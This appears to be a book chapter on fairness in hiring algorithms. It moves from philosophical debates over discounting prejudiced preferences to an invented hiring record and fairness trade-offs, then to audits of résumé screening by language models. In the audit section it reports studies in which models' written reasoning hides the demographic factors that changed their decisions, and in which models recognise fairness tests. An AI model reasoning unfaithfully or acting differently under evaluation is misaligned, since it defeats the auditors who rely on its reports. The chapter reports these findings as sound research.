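The economist John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, avoided this result by leaving some preferences out. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he counted the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully in a calm state of mind. He then excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everybody, so it cannot require anyone to help one person hurt another.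 He therefore thought that some preferences would survive careful reflection and still deserve no weight.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin separates personal preferences, about what someone will have or do, from external preferences, about what other people should have. Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theater. Forty people would use the pool and 50 would use the theater, so the theater should win. Another 20 people would use neither but support the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preferences, the pool wins by 60 to 50, and the theatergoers lose because their neighbors think less of the way they live. Dworkin argues that counting external preferences fails to treat people as equals. He adds that some preferences only look personal. For example, a white student's preference for white classmates is about his own surroundings,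 but it usually comes from what he thinks of Black people.

Dworkin's rule would ignore the preferences of both the British participants who favored a group and those who insisted on equal bonuses, because these are all preferences about what other people should receive. He would say that equality matters as a principle, whether or not most people want it. Harsanyi's rule would keep the wish for equality, but it might also keep some of the favoritism. Gagnon and Nosenzo define a taste for a group as caring more about its welfare, which need not involve malice towards anyone else. Harsanyi's rule could therefore keep the preference of a recruiter who says she has nothing against group B and simply likes to help her own people.

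Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering laundering. In *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010; first published in 1986), he writes that some preferences are so perverse that they "forfeit any right to our respect". Laundering removes objectionable preferences before the rest are added up, whereas rights protect people from the majority's preferences afterwards. One argument for laundering is that people may want some of their own desires ignored, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does. This argument justifies laundering the uneasy recruiter's decisions, but not those of the recruiter who is content with her prejudice.

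She could object that whoever excludes her preference is imposing values of their own. Somebody has to decide what counts as antisocial, including when a women's refuge wants female staff, a religious school wants teachers of its own faith, or an employer favors group B to make up for past discrimination. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects even to Harsanyi's milder step of setting aside rash or excited choices, calling it inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom.

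The objection is right that excluding some preferences requires a value judgment, but so does counting them all. Chang describes Amartya Sen's comparison of two cases in which a poor person gains the same amount of welfare, once from redistributed wealth and once from torturing someone. Treating the two gains as equally good is a moral position. A developer who copies a recruiter's hiring record to avoid imposing her own values has likewise decided that the recruiter's preferences should outweigh the applicants' interests.

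Heath's worry about freedom is strongest when a choice mainly affects the person making it. If someone reflects and still prefers films recommended by people like herself, a film service has little reason to overrule her. But a recruiter's preference can deprive an applicant of a job without the applicant's consent. The recruiter can keep her opinion, but she has no claim that her employer should act on it.

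Her claim is even weaker once a system replaces her. In Becker's model, hiring from group B causes her discomfort equivalent to five points of performance. If the company used a copy of her decisions at 20 branches that she never visits, applicants from group B who score between 60 and 70 would lose jobs there even though hiring them would cause her no such discomfort. The copied cut-off could satisfy her only if she wanted people from group B not to have those jobs at all. Dworkin would call this an external preference, and Harsanyi would call it antisocial if it came from ill will.

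## One hiring record, four corrections

An employer who decides to give a recruiter's prejudice no weight still has to decide what his system should do instead. The choice is easier to see in an invented record, in which a company's recruiters considered 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. We know how all of them would have done in the job, including those the recruiters rejected, which no real employer could know. In group A, 500 would have succeeded, and in group B, 400 would have. We call these applicants suitable and the rest unsuitable.

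| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants hired | 400 of 500 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Unsuitable applicants hired | 50 of 500 (10%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| All applicants hired | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 270 of 1,000 (27%) |
| Success rate among those hired | 89% | 89% |

The first and last rows are both calculated correctly, but they support different conclusions about bias. A suitable person had an 80% chance of a job in group A and a 60% chance in group B (first row), so a rejected applicant from group B could argue that the recruiters were biased. Someone defending the recruiters could reply that the people they hired from the two groups did equally well (last row), so by that measure there is no bias.

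### Two ways to produce the record

The record does not show whether the recruiters were prejudiced. Suppose they hired everyone who gave a strong interview and nobody else. In group A, 450 people gave strong interviews, compared with 270 in group B, and eight-ninths of those people in each group were suitable. These recruiters did not dislike group B or hold false beliefs about it. Their interviews failed to bring out the ability of many suitable B applicants.

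Suppose instead that 360 people from group B gave strong interviews, of whom 320 were suitable. The recruiters disliked group B and turned away every fourth candidate. They would have hired 270 people, 240 of them suitable, which is the same record.

In the second case, removing the dislike would raise the number of hires from group B to 360 and cut the gap from 18 percentage points to 9. In the first case, there is no dislike to remove, and the employer needs a better interview. People usually correct a system without first finding out which case applies.

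### Four responses

| Response | Hired from A | Hired from B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the record | 450 | 270 | 18 points |
| Hire exactly those who would succeed | 500 | 400 | 10 points |
| Give B the recruiters' rates for A | 450 | 380 | 7 points |
| Equalize hiring rates | 450 | 450 | 0 points |

An employer who copies the record assumes that the recruiters' decisions already express what the company should want, so he counts only departures from their pattern as errors. On that assumption, the recruiters made no mistake in turning away 160 suitable people from group B, compared with 100 from group A.

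Hiring exactly those who would succeed means treating every rejected suitable applicant and every unsuitable hire as an error. No system can do this perfectly, but a developer aims for it when she trains a system to predict performance. This aim assumes that jobs should go to the people who will do them well, as the company measures it. An employer who agrees accepts the remaining 10 points, even if bad schools caused them.

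The third response is to give suitable and unsuitable people in group B the same chances as their counterparts in group A. The employer hires 80% of the 400 suitable B applicants and 10% of the 600 unsuitable ones, for a total of 320 + 60 = 380. On this view, the error is that equally suitable people had unequal chances. Correcting it adds 80 suitable people and 30 unsuitable ones from group B, so the employer must think equal chances are worth some bad hires. This correction also leaves the recruiters' mistakes about group A in place.

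It may seem odd that this gap is smaller than the one left by perfect selection. When both groups face the same chances,

gap = (share of suitable people hired − share of unsuitable people hired) × difference in suitability

With the recruiters' rates for group A, the gap is (0.8 − 0.1) × 10 = 7 points. With perfect selection it is (1 − 0) × 10 = 10 points, and with a lottery it is zero. A small gap can therefore be a sign that the employer is choosing badly.

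Equalizing the hiring rates means treating the gap as the error. Only 400 people from group B are suitable, so if the company hires 450, at least 50 of them must be unsuitable. Someone who recommends equal rates must believe either that the figure of 400 is wrong or that the difference between 500 and 400 should not count against group B.

The responses also differ in the number of people hired, from 720 to 900. If the company has only 720 jobs, every extra job for group B means one fewer for group A. Hiring only suitable people, with an equal chance for each, would give group A 400 jobs instead of 450. Scaling the third response down to 720 hires would give it about 390, and equal hiring rates would give it 360. The people who lose those jobs may have done nothing wrong, and many would have been good at the work.

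### Deleting the group label

Many employers would rather take the simpler step of removing the column that records each applicant's group and training the system on the rest. This correction treats the use of the label as the error, and the value behind it is that nobody should be judged by group membership. Its effect on the gap depends on what else is in the files.

At one extreme, the other details show perfectly who is suitable and reveal nothing more about group. The recruiters hired 640 of the 900 suitable people and 80 of the 1,100 unsuitable ones. A system that hired at those pooled rates would take about 39% of group A and 33% of group B, a gap of 6 points. At the other extreme, surnames and birthplaces reveal everyone's group, much as they did at St George's medical school, so the system learns the old rates for each group and the gap stays at 18 points.

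*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) uses a model to show that deleting the label can also do harm when a person makes the final decision. A recruiter might believe that 50% of A applicants and 20% of B applicants are suitable. A system without the label shows her an overall figure of 45%, which is 10 points higher than she thought. If she is equally unsure about both groups, she raises both estimates by 10 points and still believes in a difference of 30. A system with the label would show her 50% for A and 40% for B.

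Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people estimated how well others had done on a maths test. Each participant saw the test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people. When that average combined men and women, participants rated women lower overall, although women had done better. When it covered only people of the test-taker's gender, the difference disappeared. Participants seem to have misunderstood how education and age relate to maths scores within each gender; the cause was not simple prejudice against women. The results are preliminary, but they do show that a system can ignore gender and still leave its users' mistakes about gender uncorrected.

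### Why the measures conflict

The third response gives suitable people equal chances but leaves the success rates of hires unequal. Of the 380 people hired from group B, 320 succeed (84%), compared with 89% of those hired from group A. Someone who judged the company by the success of its hires would conclude that it was biased against group A. Equal chances produce unequal success rates as long as the company hires some unsuitable people and the groups differ in how many suitable people they contain.

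A similar conflict affects systems that give each applicant a score. Scores are calibrated if they match the actual success rates within each group, so that 70% of the people who score 70% go on to succeed. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) add two conditions, which they call balance. The average score of suitable people should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of unsuitable people. They prove that scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups contain equal shares of suitable people or the scores predict perfectly.

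The invented record can be used to check this. Let x be the average score of suitable people and y the average score of unsuitable people, the same in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score must equal its share of suitable people:

group A: 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

group B: 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so the system must be certain about everybody and always right. Kleinberg and colleagues show that relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, because scores that nearly meet all three require nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal groups. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it applies to human judges too.

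The theorem explains a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly scored as high-risk, while white defendants were more likely to be wrongly scored as low-risk. Defenders of the tool replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. In the terms that Kleinberg and colleagues use, the critics had shown a lack of balance and the defenders had shown calibration. When groups are rearrested at different rates and prediction is imperfect, scores cannot be both balanced and calibrated. The theorem shows that some imbalance was unavoidable, but not that it had to be as large as it was.

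According to *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), the theorem describes a conflict between calibrated scores and balanced scores, and it is a misconception that calibration rules out equal error rates altogether. The employer could keep his scores calibrated and still make yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates, for instance by using a lower cut-off for group B. But he would then be openly using different cut-offs for the two groups, which American employment law generally forbids if the groups are races, and the success rates of his hires would still differ between the groups.

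### What the employer assumes about the data

The choice between these measures depends partly on whether 500 and 400 are the right numbers. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the data she has. A college might care about grit, or perseverance towards a goal, but it can observe only applicants' answers to a survey about grit. Since nobody can see the qualities themselves, the decision-maker has to assume something about how they relate to the data.

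The first assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the data reflect the qualities accurately, apart from small errors. If that is true, a decision-maker can be fair by treating people with similar data similarly. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups have essentially the same qualities, and any large difference in the data comes from the collection process. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that some verbal questions in the SAT, an American college entrance test, work differently for African American students. If the groups are equal, a decision-maker can avoid discrimination by giving them similar decisions overall.

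Each method goes wrong if the other's assumption is true. If group B has 400 suitable applicants, an employer who equalizes hiring rates will pass over better applicants from group A. If it has 500 and the data miss 100 of them, an employer who treats applicants with similar data alike will repeat that error in his decisions. The true number might also be 450, in which case the difference between the groups is real but the data exaggerate it. Friedler and colleagues allow for this possibility, but neither of their assumptions describes it.

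They also prove that a yes-or-no decision cannot be perfectly fair in their sense even when the data are accurate, because wherever the employer sets the cut-off, he hires someone just above it and rejects someone almost identical just below it.

"We're all equal" can be a factual claim that equally many people in each group would succeed, or a moral position that any difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of their local school, and should not affect the decision. Friedler and colleagues treat the two as a single axiom because they lead to the same mathematics, but the difference matters for whether a gap is an error. If an employer hired everybody for a fair trial, and 500 people from one group and 400 from the other succeeded, he should give up the factual version, but he could still hold the moral version and go on equalizing. His system would be the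 same in both cases, so nobody could tell from its decisions whether he was correcting a measurement or acting on a principle.

Some of the disagreement is about timing. A college can select for what applicants have achieved by age 18, for the potential they were born with, or for what they would have achieved if their families had been equally well off. Friedler and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer, who held that people should be responsible for their own effort but not suffer for the circumstances of their birth. People who share that principle can still disagree about the age at which responsibility begins.

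Knowing what caused an inequality may not be enough to choose a measure. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) also considers how much the outcome benefits the people affected and what moral claim they have to it. On this view, someone could reasonably insist on equal rates of admission to basic education but not of hiring for senior sales jobs, even if the same schools caused both gaps.

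### Measures that a perfect copy would pass

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) sorts fairness measures by whether a system that reproduces its training labels without error would satisfy them. A measure is bias-preserving if such a system is certain to satisfy it and bias-transforming if the system might fail it. Of 20 measures taken from a 2018 review, 13 are bias-preserving, including calibration and equal error rates, the standard behind the third response. Equal hiring rates are bias-transforming, and so are equal rates among people who share some chosen characteristic, such as salary.

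Equal error rates mean little unless the employer also says what his system predicts. If his labels are the recruiters' past decisions, a system that copies them perfectly hires 45% of group A and 27% of group B. It makes no errors in either group, so he could report that it passed a fairness test for equal error rates even though the original 18-point gap remained. If his labels record who would succeed, a perfect system passes the same test and leaves a gap of 10 points.

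Wachter and colleagues give an example from England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented pupils from sitting their A-levels, the school-leaving exams that universities use for admission. The exams regulator, Ofqual, assigned grades with an algorithm that matched each school's results to its past results. A brilliant pupil at a school with a poor record could not get the grade she deserved, and this happened more often to poorer pupils and those from ethnic minorities. After protests, the government used teachers' predictions instead. That removed an error in how individual pupils were treated, but it did not address why some schools had done badly for years.

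The authors recommend bias-transforming measures for decisions about people, because they think European Union law aims to change unequal conditions as well as ensure consistent treatment. They argue that a company that adopts a bias-preserving measure where inequality is known to exist may have to justify that choice in court. They concede that bias-transforming measures can be dangerous, since a bank that equalized its lending rates might lend to people whose salaries were too low to repay the loans, and some of them would go bankrupt.

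The name "bias-preserving" is a little misleading. Wachter and colleagues define bias as any systematic preference for one group in positive decisions, whatever the reason. By that definition, the 10-point gap under perfect selection is bias, even if the company measured success fairly. Whether to preserve that gap is a moral question, which the classification doesn't settle.

### Dividing a gap in predictions

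An employer who wants to correct errors without committing himself on that moral question could try to work out how much of the gap comes from error. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, divide the gap between a system's average predictions for two groups into three parts:

gap in predictions = real difference + difference in measurement error + difference in estimation error

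Suppose the company trains its system on managers' ratings. The managers recognize all 500 suitable people in group A but only 340 of the 400 in group B. The system learns imperfectly from these ratings and predicts success for 51% of group A and 32% of group B. Of the 19-point gap, 10 points are a real difference, 6 were added by the managers and 3 by the system. The developer could reduce the last two parts with a better measure of success and better training data. Reducing the real difference would need action elsewhere, for example in schools.

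To do this sum, the employer must know what he wants to predict. Rambachan and colleagues discuss an algorithm that helped decide which of millions of American patients would receive extra care. It was meant to find the sickest patients, but it predicted their medical costs, which produced large racial disparities in who was enrolled. If the goal was health, cost was a bad measure and the disparities were an error. But hospitals and insurers may have cared about cost itself, in which case the algorithm did what they wanted and their goal conflicted with society's. The British lender and its examiners had differed in the same way.

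Rambachan and colleagues also argue that an employer who wants a more equal result should leave the predictions alone and change the rule for using them. He would let the system use every fact that predicts success, including group membership, and then decide how much to favor group B when hiring. Removing facts from the system, or forcing its scores to be equal, may discard information that could have helped him find good B applicants. Their approach also keeps the factual estimate separate from the moral preference. But it works only if everyone agrees on the outcome to predict, and the law may forbid him to use group membership in either step.

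### When nobody knows how the rejected would have done

Everything so far has relied on knowing that 160 suitable people from group B were turned away. A real company would know only that 240 of its 270 hires from the group succeeded. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) presents a method for this situation and tests it on New York's bail records. The method's aim resembles that of the third response, in that Black and white defendants who would behave alike if released should receive the same risk score on average.

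They begin with the facts that go into the score. Suppose Black defendants have half a conviction more, on average, than white defendants who would behave the same way, perhaps because of biased policing. If an algorithm adds 4 points of risk for each conviction, this fact alone raises Black defendants' scores by 2 points. For an algorithm that adds up weighted facts,

gap in scores = sum of (difference in each fact × its weight)

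where each difference compares people who would behave alike. The researchers subtract these differences before building the algorithm. In the example, they would take half a conviction off every Black defendant's count and then work out new weights.

To measure the differences, they need to know how detained defendants would have behaved if released. As in their earlier bail study, they estimate this by extrapolating the pattern across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. This time they also extrapolate the relationship between misconduct and each recorded fact.

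A conventional algorithm used 12 facts about each defendant. Race was not one of them, yet the algorithm scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants who would have behaved the same way. The new algorithm removed this difference, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower. Arnold and colleagues call the result a rare "free lunch", but the two benefits have separate causes. Correcting for the missing outcomes reduced the error by about 12.5% without making the scores noticeably fairer. Removing the racial difference then made the scores slightly less accurate, which offset only a small part of that gain.

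The method would be harder to use on the hiring record. Some New York judges release at least 85% of defendants, so the researchers did not have to extrapolate far. The company's recruiters hired 45% and 27%, so estimating what would happen if they hired everyone would require extrapolating much further. The method also depends on using race to adjust the scores. Arnold and colleagues say its legal status is unclear, because an ordinary algorithm may be open to a claim of disparate impact, while theirs may be open to a claim that it treats people differently by race. Their scores are balanced, so they will generally not be calibrated.

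Some researchers also correct for what happens after the decision. In *Learning Representational Disparities*, Ravishankar, Shah and Neill (2025) train a model of an official's decisions alongside a model of a "desired" official, then look for differences between them. One of their examples is an agency that gives out housing vouchers. Suppose 80% of people in group A who receive a voucher find a home, but only 60% in group B do, because landlords discriminate, and nobody finds a home without a voucher. If 30% of group A receive vouchers, 24% find a home, and the agency must give vouchers to 40% of group B to reach the same figure. The desired official would therefore favor group B. Under this model, an official who gave vouchers to 30% of each group would need correcting, even though she had treated the groups identically. Calling the other official "desired" assumes that she is morally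 responsible for making up for landlords' discrimination.

### What the public thinks

These choices depend on values, so one could ask the people they affect. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 Americans, who read about an algorithm trained on past human decisions. About half read about hiring and half about bail. Some were told that, among similar people, the algorithm favored groups that had historically faced discrimination, which the researchers call affirmative. Others were told that it favored historically privileged groups, and a third set that it treated similar people alike whatever their group. A fourth set was told nothing about whom it favored. Everyone then rated how fair and objective the algorithm was, and how much they trusted and supported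 it.

In both experiments, participants rated the algorithm that treated similar people alike above the other two, regardless of their political views. In hiring, they preferred the affirmative algorithm on average to the one that favored the privileged, and the more liberal they were, the more they trusted and supported the affirmative one. In bail decisions, they rated the two about equally badly. The clearest division over the affirmative algorithm in bail decisions was by race, with white participants rating it lower than other participants did.

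Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree because they have different ideas about who is marginalized. Liberals named more groups as marginalized, and in the bail experiment white participants were less likely to name racial minorities. The researchers had expected that telling people about historical injustice would increase support for the affirmative algorithm, but they detected no effect. But they didn't specify which groups had suffered, so these participants could keep their own views about that.

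The agreement on treating similar people alike gives the employer only limited help, because participants were told that the people were similar, and the hiring record leaves that in dispute. Someone who thinks applicants are similar if they interviewed equally well might accept the recruiters' decisions, while someone who thinks they are similar if they would do the job equally well would want a correction. Both could have given the same answers in the experiment. The participants were also whiter and more liberal than an employer's applicants might be, and they all lived in one country.

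### Leaving the record alone

A cautious developer might decide to leave the data alone because of this disagreement. Every correction depends on a value that somebody rejects, and most also depend on a guess about what caused the gap. If the recruiters were only relying on poor interviews, a correction for prejudice would target a prejudice that didn't exist.

But leaving the data alone is also a moral position, as counting every preference was. Wachter and colleagues argue that anyone who preserves past decisions has judged them acceptable. In the invented record, a developer who changes nothing builds a system that keeps rejecting two in five suitable people from group B and one in five from group A.

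This shows only that copying needs a justification, not that it is wrong. An employer might check his interviews and his measure of success, find no better way to identify suitable B applicants, and decide to keep the old pattern until he finds one. He still couldn't claim to have avoided taking a position.

A better answer to the developer's worry is to choose openly. Friedler and colleagues want designers to state their assumptions about the world so that others can see which conclusions follow from them. Wachter and colleagues want companies to publish the measure they chose, along with summary statistics. The employer could announce that suitable people in both groups will have the same chance of a job, and that he expects 30 more unsuitable hires as a result. Applicants, staff and regulators could then dispute the principle or argue that 30 more unsuitable hires is too many. That is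 harder to do when a system has learned the rule from old files and nobody has written it down.

An employer who is open about his measure can still choose one that suits him. If the recruiters hired everyone in each group who gave a strong interview, and nobody else, he could promise equal hiring rates among people with the same interview result and keep that promise without changing any decisions. But anyone who read the promise would know that it depended on the interview, and could ask why so many suitable people from group B were failing it.

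## Language models that screen résumés

An employer can ask a large language model to screen résumés without supplying any hiring records. The system at St George's copied one panel, so investigators could trace a deduction back to that panel's decisions. The sources of a language model's decisions are harder to trace. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of human text. In post-training, which researchers often call alignment, the developer uses example answers and ratings to adjust the model so that it follows instructions and avoids behavior the developer considers harmful. The employer then writes a prompt that describes the job and asks for a decision.

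A gap between demographic groups can come from the model's training text, the developer's adjustment of the model, or the employer's prompt. The text contains stereotypes, which the adjustment may weaken or reverse and the wording of the prompt may bring out again. The developer chose the adjustment and the employer chose the prompt, but nobody chose the views in the text. To decide whether a gap reflects a value or an error, one therefore first has to identify whose value or error it would be.

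### Fourteen models and the same résumés

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a correspondence study on 14 models instead of employers. They took 6,006 real American postings for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. The prompt told the model that it was a hiring manager and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to call the candidate back. To compare genders, they used 48,048 pairs and 13 of the models.

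The table shows eight of the models. A positive number means the model favored white names or men, and an asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

| Model | Released | Called back | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
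| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(The callback rates come from the race comparison.)

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, favored white names by about as much as large American employers did in the most recent big field experiment. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names and four showed no clear gap. Seven of the nine gaps remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of models tested. Gender showed a similar pattern, with ten of the 12 later models favoring women and two showing no gap.

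GPT-3.5-turbo gave the white-named and Black-named candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it called back only the white-named candidate 953 times and only the Black-named one 443 times.

The evidence for a change of direction comes from a single 2023 model, which differs from its successors in more than age. Comparing models from the same company helps a little. OpenAI's models went from favoring white names to slightly favoring Black ones to showing no gap, but Meta's two Llama models were released only four months apart and differ far more in size than in date. Gao and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 family, which many employers would leave on. The prompt gave the job's title, employer and location but no description of the work, so the models had little to match a candidate against. That may be partly why their callback rates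 ranged from 13% to 91%.

### Testing the adjustment

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overshot and then improved, but they could not test this because every model they used had already been post-trained. Two other groups compared models before and after post-training, and their results differ.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had models choose between two candidates for jobs in 177 occupations. Each résumé included a block of text stating the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Adjusted models picked women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten pairs of models that differed only in post-training, the advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large in the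 post-trained model, and the disability penalty was about two and a half times as large.

Those multiples sound like strong evidence that developers' adjustments created the gaps. But models that have only been pre-trained barely respond to qualifications either, since their choices are close to random. Post-training made the choices less random, which enlarges every influence on them. In simplified form,

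log odds of choosing a candidate = consistency × (advantage in qualifications + advantage for group)

If consistency quadruples, the effect of group membership quadruples too, even though it is still worth the same number of years' education. In the ten pairs, the weight on qualifications rose to between 3.4 and 4.5 times its earlier level. Relative to qualifications, the advantage for women and Black candidates grew by roughly 10 to 50%, and the disability penalty shrank. The unadjusted models already leaned slightly in the same directions, which doesn't fit well with the theory that post-training overcorrected a preference for white men. However, those models choose almost at random, so they are poor evidence of what they learned from their training text.

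Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, used names instead of stated demographics and tested ten different pairs. Post-training moved the models towards Black and female applicants by only 1.1 to 1.5 points on average. Two models produced nearly all of the shift for race. Before post-training, Gemma 3 called back Black applicants 7.1 points less often than white ones, and Granite 4 did so 6.5 points less often. Afterwards, Gemma 3's gap was 0.2 points against Black applicants and Granite 4's was 1.0 point in their favor. In these two models, post-training seems to have corrected a bias by about the right amount.

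The more consistent change disadvantaged older applicants. Post-training lowered callbacks for applicants over 45, relative to those under 35, by an average of 3.6 points, with declines in eight of the ten models. The developer of Olmo 3, one of the model families, publishes versions from partway through training, so Bone and colleagues could trace the age gap to supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example answers. That stage also improved the model's choices between stronger and weaker applicants more than any other, so the developer could not simply leave it out.

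Post-training also made the models agree with each other more. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models disfavored rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of this agreement is about which applicants are weaker, and employers want models to identify them. But the share was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. An applicant whom one human recruiter rejects can try another firm, and the firms in field experiments vary greatly in how they treat each group. If most firms use similar models, trying another firm helps much less.

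### How much depends on the audit

An audit's result can also depend on the prompt. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found almost no gap by race or gender when models received simple prompts that told them not to discriminate. The researchers then kept those instructions but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates appeared, always in favor of Black and female candidates. For one model, Mistral Small, the gap grew from 2 points to 11.

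The effects were hard to predict. With details about Meta in the prompt, three leading models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps vanished when the models had to reason first, and returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but removing them changed little. In 63 cases where changing the candidate's apparent group reversed a decision by Claude 4 Sonnet, the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found the same kind of unmentioned preference for women and minority applicants with an automated search across seven models. In one of their loan examples, a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised approvals by 3.7 points.

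Other wording can have the opposite effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that job adverts with assertive, competitive language lowered women's scores in six models, and that adverts with coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-white candidates. An employer could therefore create a gap in scores unintentionally by reusing an old advert that contains such language.

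Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, doubt that much of the demographic bias reported in language models reflects stable preferences. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial or gender groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black names raised ratings by 0.047 on a five-point scale, which was not significant after correction. They changed callback rates by 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error rules out a gap much larger than half a percentage point.

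When four candidates in a ranking had identical files apart from their names, the models tied them every time. These ties don't prove fairness, because the models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. When the researchers asked what such a request was for, 89% of the answers identified a test of fairness or bias. The ties may therefore be weak evidence of how the models treat real applicants, whose files are never identical. To address this, the researchers also varied the candidates' qualifications, so that race was no longer the obvious difference. In those rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect in standardized terms, though the estimates are too imprecise to show that order mattered more.

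Vohra and Ravikiran's audit is good evidence that several recent models have no large gap under its prompts. However, it used only 12 basic files for each kind of decision and left out the company details that produced gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiments. Developers have also released newer models since. One of the five models, Qwen3.5-397B, favored Black names by a point in Gao and colleagues' much larger set of postings. The two results may not conflict, because the audit pools its models, which could hide a small gap in one of them.

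In a broader audit, *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) examined whether such systems are ready to use at all. They tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, adding or removing particular qualifications and asking experts to confirm which version was stronger. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them were more likely to pick the weaker one if that came second. In the other audit, the résumé that came first had the advantage.

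Yes-or-no answers also missed changes in how models rated résumés. After the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score for it fell from 72 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model still shortlisted it every time. An audit like Gao and colleagues' could miss a racial gap for the same reason, if names shift a model's assessment without often changing its yes-or-no answer.

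### Dialect and caste

The older pattern of bias, against Black people, is easier to find when something other than a name signals race. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models short biographies with different names, and short introductions written in either standard American English or African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. All 19 rated people with Black names as more hireable, by 3.1 points on average. But all 19 rated people as less hireable when the same introduction was in the dialect, by 30.5 points on average.

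The two gaps don't measure quite the same thing, since changing the dialect changes the writing as well as the writer's apparent race. An employer might reasonably want formal English for a job that involves writing to clients, but that would not justify the lower intelligence ratings that 16 of the models gave. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found prejudice against tweets in the dialect whether models judged them one at a time or in pairs, so this result seems less sensitive to the audit's design than the results for names.

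Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected for applicants' names, the signal that auditors check most often. Anyone can swap Emily for Lakisha and compare the scores, but few people test dialect. Earlier research supports this suggestion. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a 2024 study led by Valentin Hofmann found that models described African Americans favorably when a prompt named their race but judged them harshly when only dialect implied it, and that the contrast was sharpest in models trained with human feedback. Post-training may add to the problem, because the systems used to score answers often give lower scores to text in African American English.

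The evidence on caste is mixed. According to Roy and colleagues, *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models* (Zaveri and Shah, 2025), a study of Indian occupations, found more shortlisting of people with dominant-caste names. Roy and colleagues' own experiment found no average difference in scores between surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, which India's constitution protects, and other surnames. Individual scores could still differ greatly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same surgeon's résumé 30 points under the name Rahul Damor, which has a protected-group surname, and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. The researchers selected such cases after seeing the results, and some favored the protected-group surname, so the differences may be noise. Even so, losing 40 points to noise harms an applicant just as much, and an audit that compares only averages would not detect it.

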